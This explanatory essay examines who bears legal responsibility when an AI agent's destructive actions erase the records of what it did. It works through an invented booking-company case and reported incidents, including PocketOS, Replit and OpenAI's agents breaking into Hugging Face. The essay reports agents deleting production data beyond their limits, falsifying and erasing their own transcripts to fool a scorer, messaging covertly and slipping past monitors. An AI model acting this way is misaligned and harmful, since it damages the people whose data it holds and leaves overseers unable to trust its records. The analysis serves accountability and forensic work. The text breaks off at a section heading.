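# Assigning responsibility when an AI agent's destructive actions erase the audit trail

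## What is lost when an agent destroys the record of its own actions?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, a database or a web service. Companies give agents access to systems the business depends on, where an agent can delete data. It can delete the evidence at the same time, because the software that runs the model usually saves the session record as an ordinary file on the machine where the agent works. This can destroy the audit trail, which is the set of records from which an outsider could work out what the agent did, on whose authority and in what context. The people who lose something then have to argue about an event that nobody can fully reconstruct.

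Fernhill Bookings, an invented company, sells hotel rooms to tour groups. On the evening of 3 March, one of its engineers tells a coding agent to tidy the test system, a practice copy of the booking software. The agent finds a credential that also works on the live system. Within minutes it deletes the live database, and then a storage disk that happens to hold the transcript of its own session. Fernhill restores a backup made before Dana Ruiz, who runs walking holidays, booked and paid for twenty rooms. Fernhill no longer knows that Ruiz is a customer, so it cannot warn her. On 11 April she arrives at the hotel desk with her group and finds out that her booking is gone.

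Fernhill refunds the price when Ruiz shows her receipt. The replacement rooms cost her $9,000 more than the refund, and Fernhill's terms exclude such losses unless the company was grossly negligent. Whether Fernhill was grossly negligent depends on what happened on 3 March.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a real deletion on the same scale.

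### Who holds which records

Four companies are involved in running the agent. Fernhill, the deployer, put the agent to work and gave it access. The developer trained the model and supplies it over the network. The tool maker built the harness, the software that gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and usually writes the transcript. The infrastructure provider hosts Fernhill's database and disk. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they supply both a model and a coding tool.

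*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which OpenAI's coding agent works. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change. It sends the prompt to the developer's servers, where the model produces reasoning and then either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a final answer.

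The deployer's transcript is the fullest account of what the agent did. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a format for such logs, a modern harness can record the prompts, the reasoning, the replies and every tool call with its arguments and results. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found that the transcript was the richest forensic trace on the machine. Each tool call in it has an identifier that links it to its result, so an investigator can rebuild the sequence of actions.

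The record is also stored where it can easily be destroyed. OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code keep their transcripts in the user's home directory, as does GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, according to GitHub's documentation. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's transcripts are plain text protected only by the operating system's file permissions, which do little against an agent that runs under the user's own account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. An agent could also overwrite it by accident. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes a case in which an agent got the path to a user's home directory wrong and erased the directory. Logs do sometimes survive. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis of another home-directory deletion, where the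 log still showed the command responsible.

The developer has the next best copy. Codex sends the whole conversation again with each request, so the instruction, the commands and nearly all the results pass through the developer's servers. These copies can be very good evidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own independent log byte for byte. But the copies lack the last result of a session, because it never goes back to the model. At Fernhill, that result is the outcome of the command that deleted the disk. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers, and none for organisations that have arranged zero data retention. If Fernhill's developer follows the 30-day rule, it will delete its copy on 2 April, nine days before Ruiz reaches the hotel.

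The agent's reasoning is an unusual case because the deployer never has it in readable form. Anthropic's interface returns at most a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that its current models return an empty field by default. The interface also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. For customers with zero data retention, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. The deployer then has the only copy and OpenAI has the only key, so if the disk holding that copy is destroyed, the reasoning cannot be recovered.

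Even an intact transcript may not show what was in the model's context when it acted. A model can take in only so much text, so in a long session the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary, which can omit an instruction. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts how an OpenClaw user lost emails to an unapproved purge and blamed a summary for leaving out her instruction to wait for approval. Gruber and Hilgert add that OpenClaw does not permanently store the exact context the model had at each step. If Fernhill's engineer did write "test system only", the transcript might show that he wrote it but not whether those words were still in the model's context an hour later.

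The other two companies see much less. The infrastructure provider's log shows two delete requests, their times and the Fernhill credential used, but no instructions or reasoning. A tool maker whose product runs on the customer's machine may receive little beyond usage statistics. Anthropic's operational metrics for Claude Code, for example, leave out code and file paths.

| Party | What it held on the night of 3 March | What remains on 11 April |
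|---|---|---|
| Fernhill (deployer) | Transcript with the instruction, tool calls, results and encrypted reasoning | The engineer's memory |
| Tool maker | Usage statistics | Usage statistics |
| Developer | Copies of the requests and replies | Nothing, unless someone asked it to keep them |
| Infrastructure provider | Two delete requests with time and credential | The same, if its logs last that long |
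| Ruiz (customer) | Receipt and booking confirmation | The same, plus the bill for the replacement rooms |

### Four ways a record fails

Fernhill's transcript was on a disk that the agent deleted, and the simplest reading is that it was lost along with everything else there. A record can be destroyed this way without anyone intending it, if the harness keeps its files where the agent can delete them.

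Deliberate deletion differs from accidental loss in intent, but it looks much the same to an outside observer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes tests in which a fictional chief executive told agents to delete messages that incriminated the firm. In the worst category of response, the agent reasoned openly about the evidence of fraud or violence and then suppressed it. The tests involved a company's messages, not the agent's own transcript, but an agent with command-line access can reach both. People can delete transcripts even more easily. Claude Code has a purge command that deletes a project's transcripts once the user confirms. Deliberate deletion sometimes leaves traces. OpenClaw only renames the transcript of a deleted session, and Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in its runtime logs but not in the transcript, which is a sign of tampering. Investigators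 have to check quickly because OpenClaw deletes those logs after 24 hours.

A falsified record still exists but is wrong. Entries may be missing, added or rewritten, even if no one intended it. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, as released and compared its records with a log they kept outside it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, because the harness had rejected the model's reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 365 unaltered records across five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and these looked as orderly as the rest.

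The same researchers then deliberately altered records, one entry at a time, and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. A human panel, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. In all sixteen agent frameworks that the team audited, only the harness wrote the record, so a reader had nothing else in the framework's own files to check it against. An altered record is arguably worse for someone like Ruiz than a missing one, because she can at least see from a missing file that something is wrong.

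Records can also expire on a schedule. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days, and users can set the period as low as one day. OpenClaw's register of the helper agents that a session has started can lose its entries within an hour. Transcripts record whatever passes through a tool, including passwords and customers' details, and Anthropic recommends shortening the retention period to reduce that exposure. The developer that let its copy of Fernhill's session expire on 2 April may therefore have been doing what a privacy officer would want.

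Courts care which of the four kinds of loss occurred. Much of the law on spoliation, the loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, depends on whether someone meant to destroy it. But classifying an actual loss also requires records. The agent may have deleted the disk to free up space or because the disk showed what it had done to the database, and the record of its reasoning, which might have settled the question, was on that disk.

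### What the customer has to prove

In a civil case, the person who sues normally has the burden of proof. Ruiz must produce evidence on each disputed point and persuade the court by the end of the trial. If she doesn't, she loses the point, even if what she says is true. The usual standard of proof is much lower than in a criminal trial. She must show that her account is more likely than not, so she loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. English courts call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American courts call it the preponderance of the evidence.

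Ruiz can easily prove that she paid, that there were no rooms, and what the replacements cost. Gross negligence is harder to prove. She would need to know whether the engineer limited the agent to the test system or wrote something vaguer, and whether the agent asked for permission before it deleted anything and someone approved the request without scrutiny. The transcript was the natural place to look, but Ruiz never had access to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build interfaces that let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Such an interface would help Fernhill but not Ruiz, because the agent wasn't acting on her behalf and she may not have known that it existed.

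When litigants lack the other side's documents, the standard remedy is disclosure (discovery in the United States), which obliges each party to hand over relevant material in its possession. Disclosure cannot bring back a file that no longer exists. Ruiz's lawyer can question the engineer under oath, but the engineer will say, and may well be right, that he wrote "test system only".

Suppose the surviving evidence leaves three equally likely explanations: the engineer's instruction was careless, which would make Fernhill liable; the harness dropped a clear restriction when it summarised the conversation, which would make the tool maker liable; or the model acted against a restriction that was in its context, which would make the developer liable. Each explanation has a probability of one third, and the ordinary rule requires more than one half, so Ruiz loses against all three companies even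 though the court is sure that one of them is responsible. Real evidence rarely divides so evenly, but the problem exists whenever several companies could be at fault and the record that would show which one was is gone.

### Two disputes to keep apart

Ruiz's claim involves two disputes, one about what the agent did and why, and one about which person or company is responsible for it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction and warn that when several companies are involved, each may hold only part of the trace.

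Responsibility can remain unclear even when the facts are known. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. The paper leaves open whether the blame belongs with the person who asked, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, or the provider whose training left the model susceptible to that kind of pressure. Often it is also unclear under what authority the agent acted. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, examines three public incidents in which an agent's destructive action is well documented and finds that no single record in any of them shows that authority. He uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that because logs exist, they can answer the question.

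Responsibility can also be settled while the facts stay unknown. If Fernhill's terms had promised to pay for replacement rooms after any failure, Ruiz would have her $9,000 and nobody would need to ask about the agent. A court could reach the same result, without learning anything more about the night of 3 March, by assuming the facts least favorable to whichever company should have kept the transcript.

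## What records survived in real incidents?

In April 2026, PocketOS, the company in the OECD's entry, had an incident similar to Fernhill's. An agent deleted its live database and seemed to have deleted the backups too. But PocketOS could still see the command the agent had run, and a copy of the data had survived somewhere nobody at the company had thought to look.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder described the deletion of the company's production data on X on Saturday 25 April. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* dates the deletion to the previous afternoon. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, held the data. PocketOS was therefore the deployer, and three separate companies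 provided the coding tool, the model and the hosting.

The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, or test system, when it hit a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's word for a storage disk, and searched for an access token, a kind of password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he did not know it could also delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, which Railway's interface carried out in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

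Crane believed that the backups had gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old, and PocketOS went back to work with that. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Like Dana Ruiz's receipt, those records survived because they weren't in the database.

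More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane suspected that it could not, or that it had no means of recovery and was scrambling to build one. On Sunday he announced that he had the data back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

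Neither Crane nor Cooper has explained why those 30 minutes of work took more than a day to start. In his first post, Crane said he had alerted Cooper within ten minutes, and he quoted Cooper's reply that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Sunday, however, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out. Cooper may have seen a message without grasping how serious the deletion was.

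Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation of the recovery in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The agent's request had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway restored, and Cooper's statement mentions both ordinary and disaster backups.

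Railway gave a much bleaker answer to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asks for any restore point, even a low-level snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. An employee replies that a deletion made through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covers only deletions made in the dashboard. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, as Abdelwahab writes, the employee was describing what a customer could undo, not necessarily what Railway still had. A litigant who is told by a hosting company that data is gone should ask whether the company means that it has no copy left or only that the customer cannot restore it.

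The published accounts conflict in smaller ways. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would move the deletion to Saturday. Friday is almost certainly right, since Crane's customers were already missing their records on Saturday morning, and the AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. Leib also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree more substantially about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered narrower ones, limited to a single project or environment, but he concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

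What the agent did is nevertheless very well established. Crane published the command, and Railway confirmed that it had received an authenticated request and honoured it. The two companies agreed on this point despite having strong reasons to contradict each other. The deleted volume was at Railway, while the agent had been working with files on the user's machine, so the deletion did not affect the evidence there.

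The reasons for the deletion are less certain. Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a confession, but it is doubtful what such a reply can prove. He also didn't say in his post whether Cursor requested approval for the command or PocketOS had allowed it to run commands without asking, which Ruiz's lawyer would ask about early on. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, along with an old part of Railway's interface that lacked delayed deletion. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay there as well.

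### Replit and deletions on personal machines

The best-known earlier case also involved a false report of permanent loss. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a coding platform. By his account, the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing, and then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Anyone who had relied on the agent's report would have given up on data that still existed. The conversation also survived, and Lemkin posted parts of it as he went. Replit's chief executive apologised.

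Replit and Railway both ran services that held copies of their customers' data, but a person whose agent deletes files on a laptop may have no such company to turn to. Some evidence still tends to remain, as the log did in the home-directory deletion that Willison wrote about. Mike Wolak, a developer, reported in October 2025 that Claude Code had run a deletion from the root of his file system, the folder that contains all the others. The deletion produced many permission errors from system folders that his account had no right to remove. On their own, such errors show that a deletion ran and roughly how far it reached, but not which command ran or what instruction led to it.

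### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents copied data and did not set out to destroy it. But some of them falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI later let outside investigators read those transcripts.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in isolated environments and fetched software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, which they found they could use to leave one another messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, found Hugging Face credentials that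 users had exposed there, and between 11 and 13 July ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI was the developer, tool maker and deployer, and it ran the environment where the agents worked, so it held almost the whole audit trail. Hugging Face had the traces on its own servers, which were enough for it to disclose a break-in on 16 July and expand its account into a detailed timeline over the following eleven days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. Dubach cautions that data could have been taken even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying.

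For several days nobody knew whose agents had carried out the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 20 July the company worked out that the intruders were its own agents and told Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept poor records or stayed silent, Hugging Face might have been unable to hold anyone responsible, even though the attack was well documented.

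### The falsified transcripts

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

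At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, which showed either a different command from the one that had run or output that wasn't real. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none. They accept that highly successful tampering might leave no trace, but in that case they would also have expected to find some less skilful attempts, and they found none.

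The agents wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the flag without doing the task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for it, a check OpenAI had never switched on. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding things from people, and when agents discussed altering transcripts, it was always about the scorer. That makes the motive less sinister, but a false entry still misleads anyone who reads the transcript to learn what happened.

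Many agents also tried to erase evidence of what they had already done. They commonly edited the log files they could reach from inside their environment, and some deleted messages from these files in case it helped. None of this changed the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism and kept them elsewhere. The false entries still got into those transcripts at the moment of recording. Fernhill's only transcript, by contrast, was the kind of file that these agents could edit.

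Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and fewer were falsified. Sometimes an agent's environment reset to an earlier state, which wiped the most recent part of the transcript. Other transcripts stopped early for reasons the investigators could not determine. They estimate that resets alone erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

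The board was a useful second source, but it was unauthenticated, so any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages in the period carried a signature. The investigators relied instead on matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

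The copy of the board may also have been altered before OpenAI made it on 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, agents had administrator rights on a cluster of machines running Artifactory. Those rights probably made it possible to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages earlier and fail. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in a way that matters, but they had no transcripts from those last days and cannot rule it out.

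### How far the investigators could check

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board on their second visit. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the transcripts included only three of the agents that had written those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

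OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected the transcripts with a plain text search for the name of the message board. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

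They discovered the falsified entries only on this third visit. A search for deception on an earlier visit had missed them. If the investigation had ended after four days, its report would have described the transcripts as incomplete without mentioning false entries.

This is a good test that other investigators could copy. Its weakness is that both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. A company could hide a session by removing both its transcript and its messages, though that is harder than removing only one. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that they weren't, but they would have needed something like a signed log to check. Hugging Face provided one piece of outside confirmation. It reports cutting the agents off on 13 July, the same day the transcripts show them losing access to its systems.

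The order of events is less certain. The transcripts had rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that the investigators could check this method, and most of the estimates were quite accurate. One apparent falsification was still dated before the message board was founded. The investigators think that the transcript's order or their estimate was wrong, or that it was not tampering at all. The reconstructed times are good enough to show roughly what happened during the week, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether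 a warning reached someone ten minutes before or after a particular command.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words, so the investigators handed most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The analysis agents' work was uneven. One missed a large amount of data when it drew up a figure. Another summarised an episode in which an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, without making clear that this was deceptive. The search for falsified entries missed the ones made by the agent that had founded the message board. The AI reviewers that Dai and colleagues tested also had trouble detecting altered records.

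Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the researchers do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this. An internal research model was behind the other 95% or so of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or try a replay.

OpenAI also restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that its agents had used in training since May, and the further compromise of its own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. None covered the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it limited their public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents'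 reasoning, while their private report had included over a hundred. They state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this concern affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. A court-appointed expert would not have to weigh that concern. However, OpenAI let the investigators in without a court order and gave them more data each time they showed that they needed it.

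### OpenAI's own report and its critics

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' account. The two reports provide little confirmation of each other, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work, while Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was not part of their job. For the events in May and what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July, the public has OpenAI's account. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

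The report presents the break-in as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve their test, in a setting without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. It also describes the missed signals. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took that installation offline, preserved its storage, and resumed the tests two days later.

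OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, but says that in early July the existence of the message board was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. That may well be true, but OpenAI's own responders had identified the board in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, objects that the agents' probing and messaging had been growing more frequent during training and "was not that hidden". The records existed, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not connected them. The June alert is probably stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless than anything in the agents' transcripts.

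Critics also dispute OpenAI's claim, as they describe it, that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true for the graders, because no grader was checking the transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's claim about the monitors is wrong if they read the same transcripts as the investigators, but it can be true if they read a different log.

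### No case of total loss

In each of these incidents, some records survived, either on a machine the agent could not reach or in a part of the system it did not damage. They were enough to show that an agent had acted and roughly what it had done. The evidence of why it acted and who had allowed it to was much weaker.

This may reflect which incidents become public more than how often records survive. Crane could write his post because he still had the command. If an agent wiped its own transcript along with everything else, the owner might blame a failed disk or a burglar, and nobody would count the loss as an AI incident.

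| Incident | What was lost or damaged | What survived, and who held it | What it established | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, later restored | Conversation with the agent (Lemkin); a working rollback (Replit) | The deletion, and that the agent was wrong about recovery | Replit, whose chief executive apologised |
| Wolak's computer, October 2025 | The user's own files | Permission errors (Wolak) | That a deletion ran from the root folder | Claude Code, by Wolak's account |
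| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database, later restored; access to backups | The command (PocketOS); the request and offsite backups (Railway); payments, calendars and emails (others) | What the agent did and with which token; not whether anyone approved the command | Cursor and Railway, according to Crane; a "rogue customer AI" and an old interface, according to Cooper |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Small parts of most transcripts; false entries in about 7% | Transcripts and message board (OpenAI); server traces (Hugging Face) | The course of the attack and much of the agents' reasoning; exact times only by estimate | The test conditions and missed signals, according to OpenAI; OpenAI's failure to act, according to critics |

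## Can anyone tell afterwards whether the agent acted deliberately?

Fernhill's agent may have deleted the disk that held its transcript to clear space, or to destroy the evidence of what it had done to the database. Ruiz's lawyer and the developer, whose other customers run the same model, would both like to know which. They would probably ask whether the agent acted deliberately, but people use that word for several different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

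### What "deliberately" can mean

The weakest claim is awareness, which means that the agent had information showing that the deletion would destroy the transcript, and would have predicted that result if asked. A stronger claim is purpose, which means that the agent deleted the disk because the transcript was on it, and would have left the disk alone if the transcript had been somewhere else. The strongest claim is concealment, which means that the agent acted to stop someone from finding out what it had done, and would have left the transcript alone if nobody was ever going to read it.

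Knowing that a deletion will destroy the transcript, intending to destroy it, and intending to hide something are different states of mind. An agent may know that the transcript is on the disk and erase the disk anyway because it is full. It may also delete a transcript on purpose because it contains a customer's password, even though the agent has nothing to hide.

Whether an agent acted deliberately also depends on which outcome is in question. The agent at PocketOS certainly meant to delete a storage volume, since it went looking for a token that would let it do so, but this doesn't show that it meant to delete the live data of a car rental business. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins at outside companies by Anthropic's models, which raise the same problem. The models meant to break into something, but their instructions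 wrongly described their environment as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) already sorts incidents in roughly this way. It rates each one on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's intended limits, and separately on what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

An obvious objection is that software has no intentions. In law, an intention belongs to a person who can be held responsible for it, and an AI agent is not a legal person. On this view, the question of what the agent meant to do has no answer, and a court should ask instead about the people who built and deployed it.

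That is right about blame, but the agent's behaviour can still be classified. A chess program that moves its queen out of danger would have played something else if nothing had been attacking the queen. Anyone can check this by changing the position and running the program again, without deciding whether the program wants anything. Claims about an agent's awareness, purpose or concealment are also claims about what it would have done if the facts had been different. A court can use the findings as facts about a product, much as it might use a finding that a car's brakes fail on wet roads.

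### Where the answer matters

Much of Ruiz's case, including her refund and the price of the replacement rooms, does not depend on whether the agent acted deliberately. If Fernhill left a live credential where an agent working on the test system could find it, that was equally careless whatever the agent intended when it deleted the disk.

The agent's purpose might matter for punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Courts look at the defendant's state of mind, so the agent's purpose matters mainly as a warning that the defendant ignored. If the developer had already seen this model destroy logs to hide its mistakes, and kept selling it without telling anyone, a jury might well call that reckless. A party's state of mind also matters when a court punishes it for losing evidence, because the harshest American federal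 sanctions require an "intent to deprive" the other side of that evidence.

Whether the agent acted deliberately may also matter to insurers. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The agent is not the policyholder, so its purpose alone should not trigger that exclusion. But some policies cover malicious acts and operating errors on different terms, and an agent that hides what it did doesn't clearly fit either category.

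The answer matters most to people who keep incident records and to developers deciding whether to withdraw a model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a record of 44 incidents in which a large company's agent acted against its user's wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results. An accidental deletion doesn't belong in that count. If the agent wiped its transcript by accident, Fernhill can move the transcript to a safer place. But if the model tends to hide its mistakes, the problem affects every customer, and Fernhill can't solve it by moving its own log.

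### Tool calls

The agent's commands, if they survive, are the best evidence of purpose because they show what it did and in what order. Suppose Fernhill's transcript had turned up on a backup. A lawyer would check whether the agent had listed the contents of the disk before deleting it, which would help show whether it knew what was there. If the agent had copied other files to safety and left the transcript behind, that would suggest purpose. If it had just received a "disk full" error, the deletion would have a fairly innocent explanation.

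An agent can still run the same command for different purposes. During the Hugging Face attack, resets wiped parts of the transcripts. Most investigators would blame unreliable machinery, but Wijk and colleagues found that some agents were trying to trigger such resets on purpose, to erase evidence that they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, and the agents had a long history of failing at it. However, the researchers note that a successful attempt might have erased the record of itself.

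Agents can fake tool calls as well. The most advanced technique on the agents' message board replaced part of the system that runs commands, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. But the agent had to set this up first, and the setup steps appeared in its transcript, so an investigator who doubts a command should check what the agent did earlier.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning sometimes shows whether they acted deliberately. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack considered deleting log files that recorded a forbidden query, writing, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." This shows that the agent knew what it was doing and wanted to hide the query from the external scorer.

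The number of agents counted as tampering deliberately depends a good deal on the definition used. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer or action, and often it doesn't. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, detailed explanation is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

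Those models are old now, and results for newer ones are mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one step of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time, which suggests that most of the written steps had little effect on the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Some of the tasks were easy, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and a capable model may not need to reason about those. The results also don't carry over directly to an agent partway through an hour-long task.

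Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued for METR in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite this kind of unfaithfulness, in a post that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites. A hint can sway a multiple-choice answer without the model writing anything about it, but finding a log, working out who reads it and editing it without breaking anything takes several steps, and a model will often have to write some of them down. The agents at OpenAI did so at length, and they don't seem to have tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

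An agent's statement that it is deleting a log to avoid being caught is strong evidence of concealment, but if it writes only that the disk is full, that is much weaker evidence of innocence.

A reader can also trust the agent's reasoning too much. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI agents they used for analysis often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors, which would probably have missed one of the break-ins because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

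### The PocketOS "confession"

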